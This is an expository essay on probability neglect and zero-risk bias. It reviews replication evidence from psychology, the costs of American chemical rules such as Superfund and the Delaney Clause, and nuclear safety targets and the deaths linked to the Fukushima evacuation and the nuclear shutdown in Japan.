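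Other experiments measured feelings. In studies that Sunstein cites, people awaiting a shock became just as agitated when it was unlikely as when it was likely. In an experiment on risky investments, however, the odds affected what people would pay but barely affected how worried they said they were. Evidently, people can worry regardless of the odds and still consider them when deciding. Measures of worry alone may therefore exaggerate how much people neglect probability in their choices.

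Research by Peter Sandman and colleagues supports the first claim more strongly. They compared responses to radiation from nuclear waste with responses to radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. People responded the same way to nuclear waste risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, but a large difference in probability did affect their responses to radon. Zeckhauser and Sunstein attribute this to outrage, since other people create nuclear waste. Participants rated the threat and said what they intended to do, so the results don't show how much anyone would have paid.

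### What Many Labs 2 repeated

Most of these experiments were small, and a much larger one has since cast doubt on the theory behind the shock study. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated a set of well-known psychology experiments with thousands of participants, including the first experiment from the 2001 paper. In the original, 40 people chose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. When the chance of getting either was 1%, 70% preferred the kiss, compared with 35% when the prize was certain. Rottenstreich and Hsee had predicted such a reversal, because an emotional prize should lose less of its appeal when it becomes unlikely.

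Among the 7,218 people in the replication, 47% chose the kiss when it was unlikely and 51% when it was certain. The effect size, measured in standard deviations, was −0.08, compared with 0.74 in the original study, where the margin of error was from almost zero to 1.74. The new result was statistically significant in the opposite direction, but so small that emotion probably made almost no difference.

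*Many Labs 2* did not repeat the shock experiment or test any unpleasant outcome. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists no other attempt to repeat the 2001 paper, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. The payments of $7 and $10 have therefore been neither confirmed nor refuted.

The failure still matters for the claim about fear, because Rottenstreich and Hsee derived their predictions about kisses and shocks from the same assumption. Sunstein also applied the idea to hope, using it to explain why people buy lottery tickets. Someone could drop the claim about hope and keep the one about fear, since the two may work differently, but that would be a new theory resting mostly on small experiments.

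### Are probabilities ignored or distorted?

If emotion does change how people treat risk, it might make them distort probabilities more, as Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed, or stop using them. In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) tried to find out which by having the same people choose between drugs and between gambles.

Participants said what they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects. Suppose someone would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. They then choose between drug A, with a 15% chance of fever, and drug B, with a 10% chance of insomnia. Later they make the matching choice between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25. The expected losses are 3 francs and 2.50 francs, so a person who multiplies each loss by its probability will choose the second option both times. A person who ignores the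 odds and follows maximin, which the psychologists call minimax, will choose the first because its worst outcome is milder.

In the first study, 40 students switched between the matching options 46% of the time. Expected value best described the choices of 60% of them when they chose between gambles, but only 30% when they chose between drugs. The share who seemed to follow maximin rose from 5% for gambles to 45% for drugs. In a later study of 96 students, that share rose from 21% to 76%.

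These classifications left out the rival explanation, that people distort probabilities, because expected value uses undistorted ones. When Pachur and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the drug choices of each group as a whole, it did about as well as maximin. Distortion and neglect are hard to separate because extreme distortion amounts to neglect. If the weighting function is flat between impossibility and certainty, every probability in that range gets the same weight, and only the outcomes can affect the choice.

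In *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015) therefore tested the models on each person separately. They gave 82 students 44 choices of each kind, most of them designed so that prospect theory and maximin would usually predict different answers. For each person, they scored how badly each model predicted the actual choices and added a penalty for each adjustable number in the model. Prospect theory had four such numbers and maximin had one. With 44 choices, prospect theory's score before penalties had to be more than 11 points lower than maximin's for it to come out ahead. Random guessing scored 61, and they left a person unclassified if neither model did better than that.

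For the students who saw the side effects without prices, the results were:

| Best description of the person's choices | Money losses | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory (distorted probabilities) | 95% | 29% |
| Maximin (ignored probabilities) | 0% | 31% |
| Neither | 5% | 40% |

When people chose between side effects, neither prospect theory nor maximin described a majority, and the largest group followed neither model. Prospect theory's average score, including its penalty, was about 40 for money and 59 for side effects (lower is better), and 59 was barely better than a coin toss. The evidence about individuals was also much weaker for side effects. The typical odds in favour of maximin over the next best model were about 6 to 1 for people classified under maximin, whereas the typical odds in favour of prospect theory for money were above 40,000 to 1.

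In their last study, Pachur and colleagues also recorded which boxes participants clicked on to see the outcomes and probabilities. Participants opened probability boxes an average of 5.5 times per choice between gambles and 4.0 times per choice between drugs. But they opened fewer boxes of both kinds when choosing drugs, and the share of clicks on probabilities fell only from 50% to 47%. People who ignored the odds would have had no reason to open those boxes. Some may have looked at the probabilities and then disregarded them, but the clicks fit reduced attention better than complete neglect.

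It is also uncertain whether emotion caused the difference. On a ten-point scale of how upset they would be, students in the study by Suter and colleagues rated side effects at 6.3 and the matching sums of money at 5.7, a small gap to explain such a large change in behaviour. Another possibility is that people find it hard to multiply something like a fever by a probability of 15%. The researchers tested this by showing half the students the price they had put on each side effect, but this made little difference, as maximin still best described 22.5% of them. They also found that people were less sensitive to probability when a loss of money was more upsetting. But the more upsetting losses were much larger, with a median of 200 francs against 15, so size could be responsible.

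In a related brain-imaging study, *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes*, Suter, Pachur and colleagues (2015) again found that people seemed to make medical and money choices differently. They described the medical choices in terms of distortion, as showing a more strongly curved weighting function.

The two explanations predict similar behaviour near zero. Someone who ignored probability completely would see no benefit in halving a risk and the full benefit in eliminating it, which is the most extreme form of zero-risk bias. Under the average weighting function that Suter and colleagues estimated for side effects, a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.54 and a 99% chance gets 0.96. Cutting the risk from 99% to 1% would therefore reduce its weight by 0.42, while cutting it from 1% to zero would reduce it by 0.54. A policymaker would face much the same public demand under either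 explanation.

Sunstein's second claim is the well-supported one. Several research teams have found that people respond far too little to differences between small probabilities. Even with real money at stake, some people ignore a risk while others overpay for protection. Fear may make this worse, but the evidence for that comes largely from small studies, hypothetical choices and ratings of worry. The public may therefore demand protection regardless of the odds without panicking, and reassurance alone may not make people more sensitive to those odds.

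## Chemicals: laws that demand zero and what they cost

When people barely distinguish one small probability from another, the public bears no cost until a legislature or an agency acts on their demands. American law on toxic chemicals shows how such demands become rules, and economists have estimated the cost of many of those rules per death or cancer case prevented.

### From a frightening case to a statute

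In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explain how the demand builds. When a few people say publicly that something is dangerous, others who know little about it take their alarm as information and repeat it. Others have doubts but keep quiet because disagreeing would make them look callous. Each new statement makes the danger easier to call to mind, so people who judge by availability think it more likely. Kuran and Sunstein call this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade, and the activists, officials or companies who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs".

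Their main example is Love Canal, a disused waterway in Niagara Falls, New York, where the Hooker Chemical Company buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste between 1942 and 1953. The company sold the land to the local school board for $1, and a neighbourhood of more than 200 houses grew up around it. In 1976, after several wet years, the canal overflowed. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed this but reported that the levels were not threatening.

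Lois Gibbs, who became president of the homeowners' association, went door to door with a petition and kept the story in the news. The state health commissioner declared an emergency, and the governor, who was running for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families. In 1980 President Carter ordered 700 more relocated. A scientific panel that the governor had set up endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but its findings changed little. Polls showed that 80% of Americans wanted prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites. Congress passed the Superfund law that year, with $1.6 billion to spend over five years.

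EPA staff had been drafting legislation on waste sites before the Love Canal story broke, as Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge, so Love Canal was not the law's only origin. They add that such campaigns often do good by forcing attention to neglected problems. They chose their cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases can't show how often a cascade leads to a bad law.

In another of their examples, people relied on a bad estimate. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, used unfinished animal tests to calculate that Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, would give cancer to one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The television programme *60 Minutes* publicized the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. By the time the EPA announced its own estimate of 1 in 111,000, which it later lowered to 1 in 250,000, shops and many school canteens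 had removed apples. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and the manufacturer stopped selling Alar in the United States.

Parents who believed the figure of 1 in 4,200 had the wrong number rather than neglecting probability, and might have behaved differently with a better one. Gayer, Hamilton and Viscusi (2002), in *The Market Value of Reducing Cancer Risk*, found that house buyers did respond to better numbers. After the EPA released information showing that certain waste sites posed a relatively low cancer risk, house prices moved in the right direction, but rose by an average of only $56 to $87.

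Fear can do damage even when the danger is small. Schulze, McClelland and colleagues (1986), in *Improving Accuracy and Reducing Costs of Environmental Benefit Assessments*, studied a landfill near Los Angeles where a county health study had found no excess deaths. Residents were either very fearful or tended to dismiss the risk, much like the participants in the insurance experiments. The researchers estimated that worry about the landfill had cut the total value of 4,100 nearby homes by more than $27 million, a loss that a count of cancer cases would not include.

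Legislators who respond to such fears tend to promise safety rather than a particular reduction in risk. Their statutes divide substances or sites into safe and unsafe, and the enforcing agency has little reason to stop when most of the danger is gone. Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge and later a Supreme Court justice, called this the problem of the "last 10 percent" in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). Agencies remove most of a risk fairly cheaply, then spend heavily on what remains.

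*The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1997) begins with one of Breyer's examples, a waste dump in southern New Hampshire. After ten years the site was mostly clean, and one company went to court over the $9.3 million cost of removing the remaining waste. Everyone involved seemed to agree that children could already eat small amounts of the soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. Burning the soil would have raised that to 245 days. But the site was a swamp, no children played there, and nobody was likely to build on it.

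Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants to set consistent priorities across agencies. In *Science, Values, and Risk*, Kunreuther and Slovic (1997) replied that technical analysis cannot settle conflicts over values or overcome distrust of those in charge, and that more analysis might make the conflicts worse. They preferred to involve the affected public in the decision.

### The Delaney Clause

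In 1958, twenty years before Love Canal, Congress passed a much stricter law. The Delaney Clause, named after Representative James Delaney, bars regulators from treating a food additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. It makes no exception for tiny doses or risks.

Requiring zero was easier to defend in 1958, when scientists knew of few carcinogens, had no accepted way to estimate the risk from a low dose, and typically measured residues in parts per million. Later instruments could detect parts per billion and then parts per trillion. The law therefore came to cover traces that a chemist in 1958 would have reported as zero, even though its wording hadn't changed.

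A 1962 amendment let farmers give carcinogenic drugs, such as the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol, to livestock as long as approved tests found no residue in the meat. In the 1970s more sensitive tests found traces of the hormone in beef liver, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned it in 1979. By Zeckhauser and Viscusi's figures, the ban cost $132 million per expected life saved.

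The FDA tried to create an exception for trivial risks by approving two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, whose lifetime cancer risks it estimated at 1 in 19 billion and 1 in 9 million. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled that the version of the clause for colour additives allowed no such exception. If all 240 million Americans of the time had faced those risks, Red No. 19 would eventually have caused about 27 cancers, while Orange No. 17 would have had about a 1 in 80 chance of causing one. The law treated the two dyes alike, although the estimated risk from Red No. 19 was about 2,000 times as high.

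In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another appeals court reached the same conclusion about pesticide residues in processed food. The clause could do harm by keeping a new pesticide with a very small cancer risk off the market while farmers kept using an older, more dangerous one. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm.

The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA used it to revoke approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food and swallowed medicines, giving food makers until January 2027 to comply. The dye had caused tumours in male rats at high doses, through a hormonal process that the agency said does not occur in humans. The FDA acted because the clause required it to, whether or not the ban would prevent any cancers.

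Even so, the ban on Red No. 3 is a doubtful example of zero-risk bias, which means eliminating one risk when another available option would prevent more harm. Manufacturers can replace a dye at modest cost, and the money would probably not have gone to saving lives elsewhere. A flat ban also spares the agency years of argument over risk estimates. The case against the clause was much stronger for pesticides, because a ban could leave people facing a larger risk.

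### Where the Superfund money went

Superfund, unlike the Delaney Clause, never literally required zero risk. In 1986 Congress told the EPA to favour permanent treatment over cheaper measures, such as sealing waste in, and to apply relevant standards from other environmental laws. But under guidance the agency issued in 1991, a site generally needs no cleanup if it adds less than 1 in 10,000 to a person's lifetime cancer risk and poses no other significant danger. If the added risk is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, managers may still order a cleanup but have to explain why.

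Officials also paid some attention to cost. Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper analysed decisions at more than 100 sites and found that the EPA preferred burning contaminated soil to containing it, but not regardless of cost. At larger sites it seemed willing to accept up to $40 million in extra costs.

Viscusi and Hamilton examined 150 sites where the agency had chosen a cleanup in 1991 or 1992. They combined data on chemical concentrations with the number of people exposed, and estimated that the sites would cause 731 cancers over 30 years. One site, in Sunnyvale, California, accounted for 652 of these. The median cleanup would prevent 0.017 cancers, or one for every 59 such cleanups. The median cost was $384 million per cancer prevented.

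One hundred of the cleanups cost more than $5 million each, and together these made up 96% of the spending. The totals that Viscusi and Hamilton give for this group imply the following breakdown:

| Cost per cancer prevented | Sites | Total cost | Cancers prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $5 million | 5 | $72 million | 704 |
| $5 million to $100 million | 21 | $521 million | 22 |
| Over $100 million | 74 | About $1.5 billion | 3 |

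The first five cleanups prevented cancers for about $100,000 each, while the last 74 took about 70% of the money and prevented three cancers.

Breyer described a different problem, the cost of removing the last tenth of the waste. These figures give the cost of cleaning a whole site, and at most sites even the first and cheapest work could prevent almost no cancers. The agency lost far more by spending on sites that endangered few people than it could have lost by cleaning dangerous sites too thoroughly.

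This is partly because the EPA looked at the risk to one exposed person, not at how many people were exposed. A review published by the Independent Institute, an American think tank, illustrates this with two sites that would each cost $200 million to clean. At site A, 1,000 people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of cancer. At site B, 40,000 people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance. The EPA's approach puts site A first, although cleaning it would prevent one expected cancer and cleaning site B would prevent four.

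The agency also assumed that people would one day live on any site where housing was feasible, without considering how likely that was. Viscusi and Hamilton calculated that counting only risks under current land use, with a cleanup threshold of 1 in 10,000, would have removed 40 sites from the programme and saved $420 million, but resulted in three additional cancers. Treating a possible exposure as certain comes close to probability neglect, although here it came from official procedure rather than fear.

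Other cautious assumptions compounded one another. The EPA assumed that an adult drank two litres of contaminated water a day for 30 years, when the averages were 1.4 litres and nine years. Those two assumptions alone made the estimated risk almost five times as high as the averages would. At the 67 sites where Viscusi and Hamilton could make the comparison, the risk from the most dangerous route of ingestion exceeded the 1 in 10,000 threshold at 94% of sites under the EPA's assumptions, but at only 54% under average ones.

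Some strict requirements were much better value than most of the programme. Nineteen sites fell below the 1 in 10,000 threshold and qualified for cleanup only because of standards from other laws. Cleaning them up cost $150 million and prevented 18 cancers, or about $8 million per cancer.

### Political pressure and public preferences

*Are Risk Regulators Rational?* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1999) used data from 130 sites to test what drove cleanup decisions. Political variables and biases in risk perception largely explained how strict a risk target officials set. Officials did not distinguish risks to actual residents from risks to hypothetical ones. Political factors also affected how much the agency spent per cancer prevented, especially at the least efficient cleanups.

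Local pressure did not necessarily help the people in most danger. Viscusi and Hamilton reported in 1997 that, among areas with similar pollution, sites were less likely to get on the national priority list where minority populations were larger. But among the larger cleanups, those that cost under $5 million per cancer prevented were in areas where minorities averaged at least 32% of the population, compared with 17% across all the sites. Ranking sites by cancers prevented per dollar would therefore have favoured minority communities.

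These statistics cannot show why communities pressed for cleanup. Residents may have wanted to eliminate a risk, to protect their home values or, like many people in the landfill survey, to make a polluter deal with its own waste.

*An Evaluation of Public Preferences for Superfund Site Cleanup* (Schulze, McClelland and colleagues, 1995), an EPA-funded pilot survey, found that many respondents accepted less than complete cleanup once they saw the price. Respondents imagined living a mile and a half from a contaminated landfill and chose among five options, from doing nothing to removing all the waste. When every option was cheap and complete cleanup carried no risk, nearly half chose complete cleanup. When the researchers raised its price to a more realistic $50 per household per month for ten years, the most popular choice became covering the landfill and building a barrier to protect the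 groundwater. The choices implied that people valued this partial solution at 70% to 90% of what they would pay for complete cleanup.

The sample was small, with 161 people answering the landfill questions in four versions, and the payments were hypothetical. But the result suggests that the preference for zero depends heavily on who pays. Respondents were told that each community would pay for its own site, whereas the real law makes polluters pay where it can. Residents near a real site may therefore be in a position close to the cheap version of the survey, where it is sensible for them to ask for complete cleanup even if that is a poor use of money for the country.

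Removing waste also carries risks. At a contaminated mine near Aspen, Colorado, residents supported a referendum against complete cleanup because the work would probably have exposed them to more danger than leaving the waste contained.

### What a count of cancers leaves out

The policy analyst Katherine Probst reviewed Viscusi and Hamilton's later book in *The Superfund Debate* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000). She criticized them for measuring benefits mainly in cancers prevented while counting the entire cost of each cleanup. At mining sites, which are among the most expensive to clean up, the main health concern is often damage to the nervous system from lead. A cleanup that protected children from lead would look worthless in an analysis that counted only cancers.

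Later research found another omission. Currie, Greenstone and Moretti (2011), in *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health*, compared births before and after cleanups in five large states, with mothers living two to five kilometres from a site as the comparison group. They found that living within two kilometres of a site before cleanup was associated with a 20% to 25% higher risk of congenital anomalies. If the sites caused that increase, the cost per serious illness prevented is lower than the cost per cancer prevented. How much lower depends on how many babies are born near each site.

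Viscusi and Hamilton counted about 113,000 people living within a mile of the sites they studied who faced exposure to some chemical above the level considered free of non-cancer risk. Cleaning only the sites where a cancer could be prevented for less than $100 million would still have protected more than 100,000 of them. The sites that mattered for cancer were mostly the same ones that mattered for other illnesses, so ranking them by cancers would have neglected few of the people at risk. But the count includes anyone above the threshold, whether the likely harm is a rash or a birth defect.

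Probst also defended the focus on individual risk, because pollution may spread slowly and affect only a few people near a site, at least at first. A programme that ranks sites by total cancers would leave those people unprotected. This fairness argument would justify some of the spending in the table's last row, but someone who accepts it still has to decide how much to spend on each person. Spending about $500 million to prevent each of three cancers is hard to defend as fairness to a few if the same money could protect other people who face an equal risk.

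In 1995, the EPA changed its policy to base cleanups on how people are likely to use the site in the future. This led to cheaper cleanups that leave more waste in place and are safe only while someone enforces the limits on building and digging. As Probst pointed out, Love Canal became a disaster area because a town built houses on a former industrial site. People might someday live on a cleanup site, but the old policy was wrong to treat that as certain.

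### The benzene decision and "significant risk"

In 1980 the Supreme Court required the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to assess how large a risk was before regulating it. OSHA had cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that no level of a carcinogen was known to be safe, so employers should reduce exposure as far as feasible. It had not estimated how many workers the change would save.

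A plurality of the justices held that a safe workplace need not be risk-free, and that OSHA first had to show a "significant" risk. They did not set an exact threshold, but said that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from drinking chlorinated water clearly could not count as significant. They added that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene if it carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of death.

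Sunstein cites the ruling as evidence that American courts have some understanding of probability neglect and treat it as grounds for striking down a rule. He also cites a 1991 decision, *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, in which a court rejected a regulation because its costs were disproportionate to its benefits.

The requirement delayed the limit by about a decade. OSHA had ignored probability when it first chose 1 part per million, but when it later estimated the risk, it found the risk large enough to support the same limit, which it adopted in 1987. The public health researchers William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan calculated in 1989 that exposures above that limit during the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths from leukaemia.

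Even after the benzene decision, once OSHA has shown that a risk is significant, it can tighten the limit as far as employers can feasibly go. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1981 that the agency did not have to balance costs and benefits when regulating toxic substances. The benzene decision moved the threshold for regulation above zero, but the law still treated each risk as either significant or not.

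### Cost-per-life tables and their critics

If some rules cost hundreds of millions of dollars for each cancer they prevent while cheap protections go unfunded, the money could save more people elsewhere. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tammy Tengs and colleagues, 1995) compared estimates for 587 measures by cost per year of life saved, which gives more weight to preventing a child's death than an old person's. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

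In a 1996 study, Tengs and John Graham examined 185 measures with national data on costs and effects. The country was spending about $21 billion a year on these measures and saving some 57,000 lives. They estimated that spending the same sum on the most cost-effective measures first would have saved about 60,000 more. Graham and others used this estimate to argue that bad priorities were killing people.

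The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling criticized such comparisons in *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998). She focused mainly on a 1986 table by the economist John Morrall, which includes the figures Zeckhauser and Viscusi gave for aircraft cabins and diethylstilbestrol. She showed that some of the most expensive entries were proposals that agencies had rejected or never put into effect. Morrall had also replaced some agencies' estimates of risk with lower ones and discounted future deaths at 10% a year.

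Discounting greatly raises the estimated cost per death averted for rules that prevent cancer, which often appears decades after exposure. Suppose a rule costs $10 million now and prevents one death in 30 years. Without discounting, it costs $10 million per death averted. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the figure is $24 million, and at 10% it is $174 million. A rule against accidents, which prevents deaths straight away, has the same cost per death averted at any rate. A high discount rate therefore makes rules on chemicals look worse than rules on accidents, even if they prevent just as many deaths for the money.

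Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman later objected on similar grounds to the figure of 60,000 lives. Most of the environmental measures in the study by Tengs and Graham had never taken effect, so the country wasn't spending money on them that it could redirect. The study therefore could not show that environmental regulation was causing 60,000 deaths a year, though it might show that the country was neglecting cheap ways to save lives.

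Defenders of the tables replied that some discounting is unavoidable. If money grows at 3% a year and future lives count as much as present ones, an agency could always save more people by investing its budget and waiting, so it would never act. That is a good argument for discounting lives as well as costs, but it doesn't justify a rate as high as 10%. Heinzerling answered that a rule on carcinogens benefits people as soon as it ends their exposure, not only when they would otherwise have died. In 2003 Morrall published a new table, restricted to final rules, and still found that safety rules saved lives much more cheaply than rules on carcinogens.

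Choosing a measure also involves judging whose safety matters. Kunreuther and Slovic give the example of American coal mining between 1950 and 1970, when accidental deaths fell sharply per ton of coal but rose slightly per miner. Both figures are correct, but a government that needs a fixed amount of coal may prefer to count deaths per ton, and a union leader deaths per miner.

Heinzerling's criticisms mostly don't apply to Viscusi and Hamilton's Superfund results. The results come from cleanups that the EPA had actually chosen, they use the agency's own cautious assumptions about risk, and the median of $384 million per cancer prevented involves no discounting. When Viscusi and Hamilton used average chemical concentrations, assumed that cancers took ten years to develop and discounted both costs and benefits at 3%, the median rose to $6.4 billion. Discounting at that rate for 40 years, the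 longest delay in the calculation, would raise the cost per cancer only about threefold, so most of the increase must come from the lower concentrations. Even under the original assumptions, the EPA could have prevented 704 of the 731 cancers for less than 4% of what it planned to spend.

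## Nuclear power: safety rules, Fukushima and the deaths from alternatives

Excessive caution cost money at most Superfund sites. In nuclear power it can also cause deaths, because a country that closes a reactor still needs electricity. If power stations burn more coal, people breathe more smoke, and if electricity becomes more expensive, some people heat their homes less. Economists have estimated both effects for the years after 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan.

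Yet nuclear regulators were also among the first officials to state in numbers how much risk they would accept.

### A target above zero

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from people's behaviour an answer to the question now usually phrased as "how safe is safe enough?" He compared the benefits of activities such as skiing and flying with their death rates per hour. People seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times as high from activities they chose as from those imposed on them. The risk of living near a reactor is mostly imposed, so by this test a reactor must be very safe, though not perfectly so.

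Starr assumed that a society has accepted the risks it lives with. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues questioned this in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) by asking people directly about 30 activities and technologies. Respondents thought most of the current risks were too high and saw nuclear power as unusually dreadful and unfamiliar. A death rate may persist only because the people at risk have no power to lower it.

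Serious accidents are too rare for a regulator to check whether a reactor meets a safety target by counting them. Probabilistic risk assessment instead estimates the frequency of such accidents from the failure rates of parts. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, work out which safety systems would then have to fail, and multiply the probabilities along each path.

Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 10 years and then needs one of two diesel generators to keep its reactor cool. If each generator fails to start one time in 50, and the failures are independent, the plant loses all power once every 25,000 years (1/10 × 1/50 × 1/50). Now suppose that once every 1,000 years a flood cuts off outside power and disables both generators. The plant then loses all power about once every 960 years. Analysts who left out the flood would underestimate the rate of total power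 loss by a factor of 26.

The first large assessment was the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the engineer Norman Rasmussen led for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and which appeared in 1975. It estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A review panel endorsed the method in 1978 but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary. Two months later, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk.

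In 1986 the NRC adopted two numerical safety goals. Each limits the risk from a nuclear plant to 0.1% of a risk people already face. Because the goals are hard to apply directly, the agency also uses two simpler benchmarks for the reactor itself:

| Goal or benchmark | Limit per year |
|---|---|
| Prompt death in a reactor accident, for an average person within 1 mile | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million |
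| Death from cancer caused by the plant, for an average person within 10 miles | 0.1% of the risk from all other causes, or about 1 in 500,000 |
| Serious damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor |
| Large release of radiation before people nearby can leave | 1 in 100,000 per reactor |

These are aims, and a plant that misses one does not automatically break the law. They still set an explicit risk tolerance, and some researchers have proposed similar numbers for AI. If 400 reactors each exactly met the third benchmark, there would be one damaged core every 25 years on average.

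The NRC also adopted a qualitative goal that nuclear power's risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways of generating electricity. Officials who follow this goal have to ask what would replace a reactor before deciding it is too dangerous.

### Why radiation rules pull towards zero

Radiation protection instead rests on the linear no-threshold model (LNT), under which the extra risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and even the smallest dose carries some risk. The main evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. In its July 2026 proposal on radiation rules, the NRC cites the finding that their cancer risk is proportional to dose down to about 10 rem, below which the evidence becomes unclear.

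People receive 0.3 to 0.4 rem of radiation a year from natural sources, according to E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026). American rules allow a nuclear plant to expose a member of the public to an extra 0.1 rem a year and a worker to an extra 5 rem a year. By a common estimate, each rem adds about 1 in 2,000 to a person's lifetime chance of dying of cancer.

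Small doses are hard to study because cancer is common. If a million people each received an extra 0.1 rem, LNT would predict 50 extra cancer deaths. But about 200,000 of them would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone would typically move that number by about 400 in either direction, so the extra 50 could not be detected even with a perfect record of every death.

In *Cancer Mortality after Low Dose Exposure to Ionising Radiation*, David Richardson and colleagues (2023) studied about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States who had been exposed to radiation over many years. Deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, and they found no sign that the increase per unit of dose was smaller at low doses. They lacked direct data on smoking, but excluding lung cancer made little difference to the results.

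Critics of LNT point out that cells repair damaged DNA, so a dose spread over years may do less harm than the same dose received at once. The French Academy of Sciences made a similar argument in 2005. Some critics also believe that small doses are beneficial. Petitioners asked the NRC to abandon LNT on that ground in 2015, and it refused in 2021, noting that no authoritative scientific body supported the idea as a basis for rules. Steven Biegalski, a nuclear engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told E&E News, more modestly, that there is really no evidence of harm at the current limits. His claim is defensible for a single year's dose, but a worker who received 5 rem a year would reach 10 rem in two years, a dose at which the bomb survivors had extra cancers.

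Under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, cutting a dose from 1 rem to zero prevents as much cancer as cutting it from 5 rem to 4, so the model doesn't give reaching zero the extra value that the certainty effect would. The pressure to approach zero comes from a second rule, which requires companies to keep exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already below the limit. Since LNT implies that every further cut prevents some harm, only the word "reasonably" limits how far a company must go.

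The NRC has a dollar figure that could define "reasonably" in ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"). The American Institute of Physics gives $5,200 per person-rem (one rem received by one person) as an example of a cost threshold. At one death per 2,000 person-rem, this comes to about $10 million per death averted. ALARA with that ceiling would be close to the equal-returns rule, and the ceiling is far below the cost per cancer prevented at a typical Superfund site. The NRC says that companies vary widely in what they will pay to avoid a dose, and that their benchmarks are generally well above its own. It blames vague wording and fear of enforcement, which have led companies to apply almost any available measure "without a reasonable stopping point".

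Without ALARA, however, the limits permit a good deal of risk. By the estimate above, each year at 5 rem adds about 1 in 400 to a worker's chance of dying of cancer.

### Evacuation and dearer electricity in Japan

About 160,000 people left their homes around Fukushima Daiichi. A United Nations scientific committee later found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation, though it would not expect to detect a small rise in cancer. Leaving was much more dangerous. Officials in Fukushima Prefecture have certified more than 2,300 deaths as related to the disaster, from causes such as interrupted medical care, exhaustion and suicide.

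Local panels certify these deaths so that families can receive payments, and the panels do not separate deaths caused by the nuclear evacuation from those caused by the earthquake and tsunami. A comparison with the neighbouring prefecture of Miyagi suggests that the evacuation caused most of these deaths. The tsunami killed about six times as many people in Miyagi as in Fukushima, yet Miyagi has certified fewer than 1,000 related deaths.

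In *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2013), Shuhei Nomura and colleagues studied residents of five evacuated nursing homes. The death rate after the evacuation was about 2.7 times as high as before. It varied widely between the homes, which suggests that haste and poor care on the journey caused much of the increase, and that a slower or better-planned evacuation would have killed fewer people.

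The first evacuation orders may still have been justified. In the week after the tsunami, officials did not know how much radiation would escape, and they had to consider much worse outcomes than the one that followed. Keeping people away for years is harder to defend in places where measurements had by then shown a modest dose.

Japan also closed its other reactors. Nuclear power had supplied about 30% of the country's electricity. Imported fossil fuel replaced it, and the price of electricity rose by as much as 38% in some regions. Prices rose by different amounts because regions had depended on nuclear power to different degrees. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used those differences to estimate how much less electricity people used as it became more expensive, and how many more of them died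 in very cold weather.

They concluded that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, slightly more than the 1,232 deaths that an earlier count attributed to the nuclear evacuation. The cities contain 28% of Japan's population, so if the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,600, not counting anyone harmed by smoke from the extra fossil fuel.

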